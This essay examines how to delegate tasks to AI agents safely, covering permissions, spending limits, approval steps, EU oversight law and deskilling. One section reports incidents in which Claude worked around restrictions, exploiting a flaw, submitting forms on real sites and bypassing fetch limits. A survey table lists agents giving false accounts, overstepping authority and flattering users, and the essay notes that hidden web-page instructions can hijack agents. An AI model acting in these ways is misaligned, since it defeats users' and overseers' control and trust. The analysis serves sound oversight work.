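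A different objection is that these theories describe ideal reasoners. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility, but real models can give different answers when only the wording changes. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if universal delegation is hard to justify even with an ideal agent, it will be harder with a real one. This is convincing, because an agent that reverses its choice for no good reason must choose badly at least once, unless the options are equally good. The reply doesn't support their more optimistic conclusion about delegating one kind of decision, because an agent whose behaviour shifts with the wording may do well in tests and badly in use. However, the expected-loss rule requires only an error rate, measured on questions worded as users word them, so it can be applied even if the agent isn't rational.

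The rule also requires you to know your own accuracy, which people often misjudge, as they did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Delegating can also change your accuracy. Lange warns that experts who always defer may lose the skill to notice when the AI is wrong. If your accuracy in the opening example fell from 85% to 75% for lack of practice, the expected cost of deciding for yourself would rise from $170 to $270. The rule would then favour delegation more strongly, even though the AI hadn't improved.

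## How should delegation be arranged in practice?

The expected-loss rule helps you decide whether to hand a task over, but not what the AI may do while carrying it out. Suppose you ask an AI agent to book your flights and a hotel for a friend's wedding in Lisbon, for under $1,200. It will need your dates, passport details and a way to pay. It might find a better fare than you would, but it might also book the wrong weekend or pay for the same room twice.

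In February 2026, Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for delegating such tasks. Much of it concerns future markets in which AI agents bid for work and pass parts of it on to each other, but many of its rules also suit one person with one agent. They report no experiments, so any support for the rules must come from argument or other people's research. For the trip, the most important features of a task are how easily you can check the result and whether you can undo it. A draft itinerary and a non-refundable flight booking are equally easy to check, but you can easily change the itinerary, whereas you can't get your money back for the flight.

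### Stating the aim

Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until someone can check the result of every part. You can check whether an agent booked "a direct flight that lands before 2 p.m. on Friday", but "a nice hotel" is too vague to check, so the agent should send you three hotels and let you choose. For very small tasks, they accept that this preparation would take more effort than it saves.

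You should also say exactly what the agent must not do, because specific bans worked better than general reminders in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. An agent told only that you want the lowest fare might claim a student discount you don't qualify for.

### Permissions and spending limits

You use instructions to tell an agent what you want, but its permissions determine what it can do. Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent only the access its task requires, and for risky tasks only for as long as the task lasts. Your agent could read your calendar for the month of the wedding but not your email, and it would lose access to your card once it had paid for the trip. If it passes the hotel search to a second agent, it should pass on only the access that the search needs. These limits matter partly because web pages can contain hidden instructions, which an agent with valid access to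 your card might follow.

For payments, Tomašev and colleagues point to a protocol called AP2, in which you sign a digital mandate that lets an agent spend up to a set amount. The limit should cover the whole task. If you allow $600 per payment and the agent gets stuck and books a $500 room five times, you lose $2,500 although no payment broke the limit. A total limit of $1,200 would block the third payment. However, a limit doesn't stop the agent from booking a room in the wrong city. When they wrote, AP2 also had no built-in way to hold a payment until someone had checked the booking, or to recover the money afterwards.

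### Claude's actions on real websites

Agents don't always respect restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident involving Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

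Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

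These examples don't show how often agents behave like this, but they do suggest putting limits outside the agent's control. A rule to stop before submitting a form works only if the agent follows it. If the browser holds every form until a person releases it, the agent can't submit one by accident, even if it loses track of the rule. Technical limits can fail too, as the other incidents show, so the safest are those the agent has no means of changing. For the trip, that means setting the spending limit with your bank, not just in the prompt.

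### How agents fail the people who delegate to them

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected or wanted, and left out complaints that the agent lacked the ability. They listed types of failure from 120 posts, then used GPT-5.1 to search for types they had missed, which added six. The final list has 23 types in seven groups. GPT-5.1 then classified all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. The table gives each group's share, with invented examples from the Lisbon trip.

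| Group | Share of failures | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping too soon | 29.0% | The agent reloads the same fare page all night |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | It books a flight with a stop after you asked for a direct one |
| Giving a false account | 17.3% | It reports a hotel booking that it never made |
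| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It buys a non-refundable ticket without asking |
| Flattery, overconfidence and similar faults | 6.8% | It praises your choice of a 20-minute connection |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It gives your passport number to a site that doesn't need it |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | It stays within the budget by leaving out the flight home |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Most of the posts came from programmers and hobbyists, and people tend to post about unusual or annoying events. On a small sample labeled by human annotators, the classifier was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

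Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about running on, waste and stopping too soon rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models now follow instructions better, so people give them longer tasks, in which the models have more chances to get stuck.

They also surveyed 73 experienced users, almost half of them software engineers. Each read about five of the 23 failures and said whether they had experienced them, how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Of the 17 people asked about agents that gave in to them against the evidence, 15 had experienced this. Only 5 of 17 had used an agent that bypassed a security control, and only 1 of 14 had used one that exposed information. People generally thought the more serious failures would be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease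 of noticing was −0.61).

This is a problem for anyone who plans to supervise an agent by watching it. But the survey measured only opinions about what people would notice. Someone who missed a failure would have reported never experiencing it, so failures that are hard to notice may be more common than the answers suggest.

When asked what they would do differently in the long run, users who had experienced a failure most often proposed better instructions. Those who had only imagined it were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions. Mittal and colleagues consider the first group more pragmatic, but they did not test whether either remedy works. Rewriting a prompt is quicker than changing permissions, but a user whose agent has already ignored one instruction has reason to doubt that it will follow the next.

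### Monitoring, approval and review

You can monitor an agent's steps or only its results. Checking the results is enough for most of the trip, provided you look at the airline's confirmation and not the agent's summary. False accounts of what the agent had done made up 10% of the failures reported on Reddit. One programmer in the survey had learned to inspect the agent's changes before accepting them, "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

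Some steps need a check beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues would require an agent to get explicit confirmation before anything irreversible or highly consequential. They also warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thought. Suppose the trip takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each one wrong with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is

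$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

That is too high to ignore, but few people would read 20 requests carefully. If only the flights and the hotel are hard to undo, two requests may be enough, as long as each shows the dates, names, total price and cancellation terms. You could then see a mistake from an earlier step, such as the wrong weekend, before it cost you anything.

A user's approval can matter even if the agent would have chosen well. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regretted delegating when an agent went beyond what they had authorised, even though they rated the final result a success.

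After the trip, you can review how much the agent did on its own. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for autonomy, or how independently an agent acts in practice, and tests it in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each firm orders stock from the next. The score was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped the firms further from the customer and harmed those closer. More autonomy therefore doesn't reliably mean better or worse decisions, and a simulated supply chain can't show how much is safe for booking travel.

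It would still be useful to record just how many purchases the agent made, how many it referred to you, and how many of those you changed. If you have approved 50 referrals in a row, either the agent is very good or you have stopped reading them. An employer could check by occasionally inserting a wrong booking and seeing whether the approver catches it.

Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent with a good record work under looser limits. They note that an agent can build such a record by accepting only easy tasks. Ten train bookings without a mistake are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a trip that requires three connections and a visa.

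### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

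These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article applies to decisions that organisations make about people, so it doesn't stop you from delegating your own.

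A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk click "approve" on every refusal. European data protection authorities advise that a token gesture like this doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

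### Does a nominal check protect anyone?

Critics of such rules doubt that the human check works. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look safe enough to use. The experiments on advice largely support his first point, since Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial Sánchez describes, a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy, though without an untrained group, such a trial can't show whether the training helped.

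A weak check can also be unfair to the person who performs it. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they could not really control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Tomašev and colleagues want delegation arranged so that nobody is put in this position.

Defenders rightly reply that someone must be answerable and that an AI system can't pay compensation or lose a licence, but that someone need not be the person who clicks "approve". In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though no employee had checked the chatbot's answer.

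Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar rule, the liability firebreak, for chains of agents. At set points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. If your AI travel agent used a second agent that booked the wrong week, you would claim from the company behind the first agent, and that company would claim from the one behind the second. The rule would require law and insurance as well as software, because an agent has no money of its own.

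The need for accountability therefore does little to justify a nominal human check. It is a good reason to make a company liable for its system, since the company can improve it. A human check is worth adding where the reviewer has the time, the information and the power to reject the system's decisions. Without these, the check catches few errors and may shift the blame to the person least able to prevent them.

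### Can people stay competent to oversee?

A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a bad decision, and may lose it through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the doctors used the AI for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

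The drop may not be due to lost skill. The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They may also have made less effort when the AI was off. Three months is too short to show whether the drop lasts.

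Later research had not settled the matter by the autumn of 2026. Sánchez searched four databases up to August of that year. Of the review's nine main studies, this before-and-after study is the only one about loss of skill. Sánchez treats such evidence as a signal to investigate and concludes that the size and duration of any effect remain unknown. The review also cites experiments in which people who read scans did much worse when the AI had missed a cancer. These results fit the worry about oversight, but they show reliance on the AI at the time, not a lasting loss of ability.

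In two randomised trials, however, AI assistance raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If AI adds 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, and having used it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, detection improves overall as long as doctors use it in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals and patients. It also doesn't show how well a doctor who has lost practice can catch what the AI misses.

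Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an AI could do, to keep them in practice, and giving junior staff tasks that stretch their skills. They offer no evidence that this works, or about how much practice is enough. Losing a skill matters only if somebody will need it. You can safely forget how to compare air fares, but a hospital needs doctors who can still find adenomas when the software is down.

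### Which safeguards have experimental support?

| Safeguard | Support |
|---|---|
| Banning a specific act in the instructions | Experiments by Köbis and colleagues, with models that developers have since replaced |
| Having people judge before they see the AI's answer | Simulations by Berger and colleagues, based on real judgements |
| Giving reviewers feedback and a reward for being right | One experiment by Shaw and Nave, which tested the two together |
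| Ruling out some options in advance | Economic theory and a laboratory game between people |
| Limiting access and spending | Argument, and long practice in computer security and banking |
| Approving irreversible steps | Argument, while experiments on advice show that people miss many errors |
| Liability firebreaks | Argument |
| Regular practice without AI | Argument, with uncertain evidence that skills decline |

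A safeguard can be strong even if no experiment has tested it. If your bank enforces a $1,200 limit, the agent can't spend more than that from your account. An approval step depends on whether you read what you approve, and people did badly at this in the experiments. It therefore makes sense to set the limit first, at an amount you could afford to lose, and to treat your own approval as a second safeguard.
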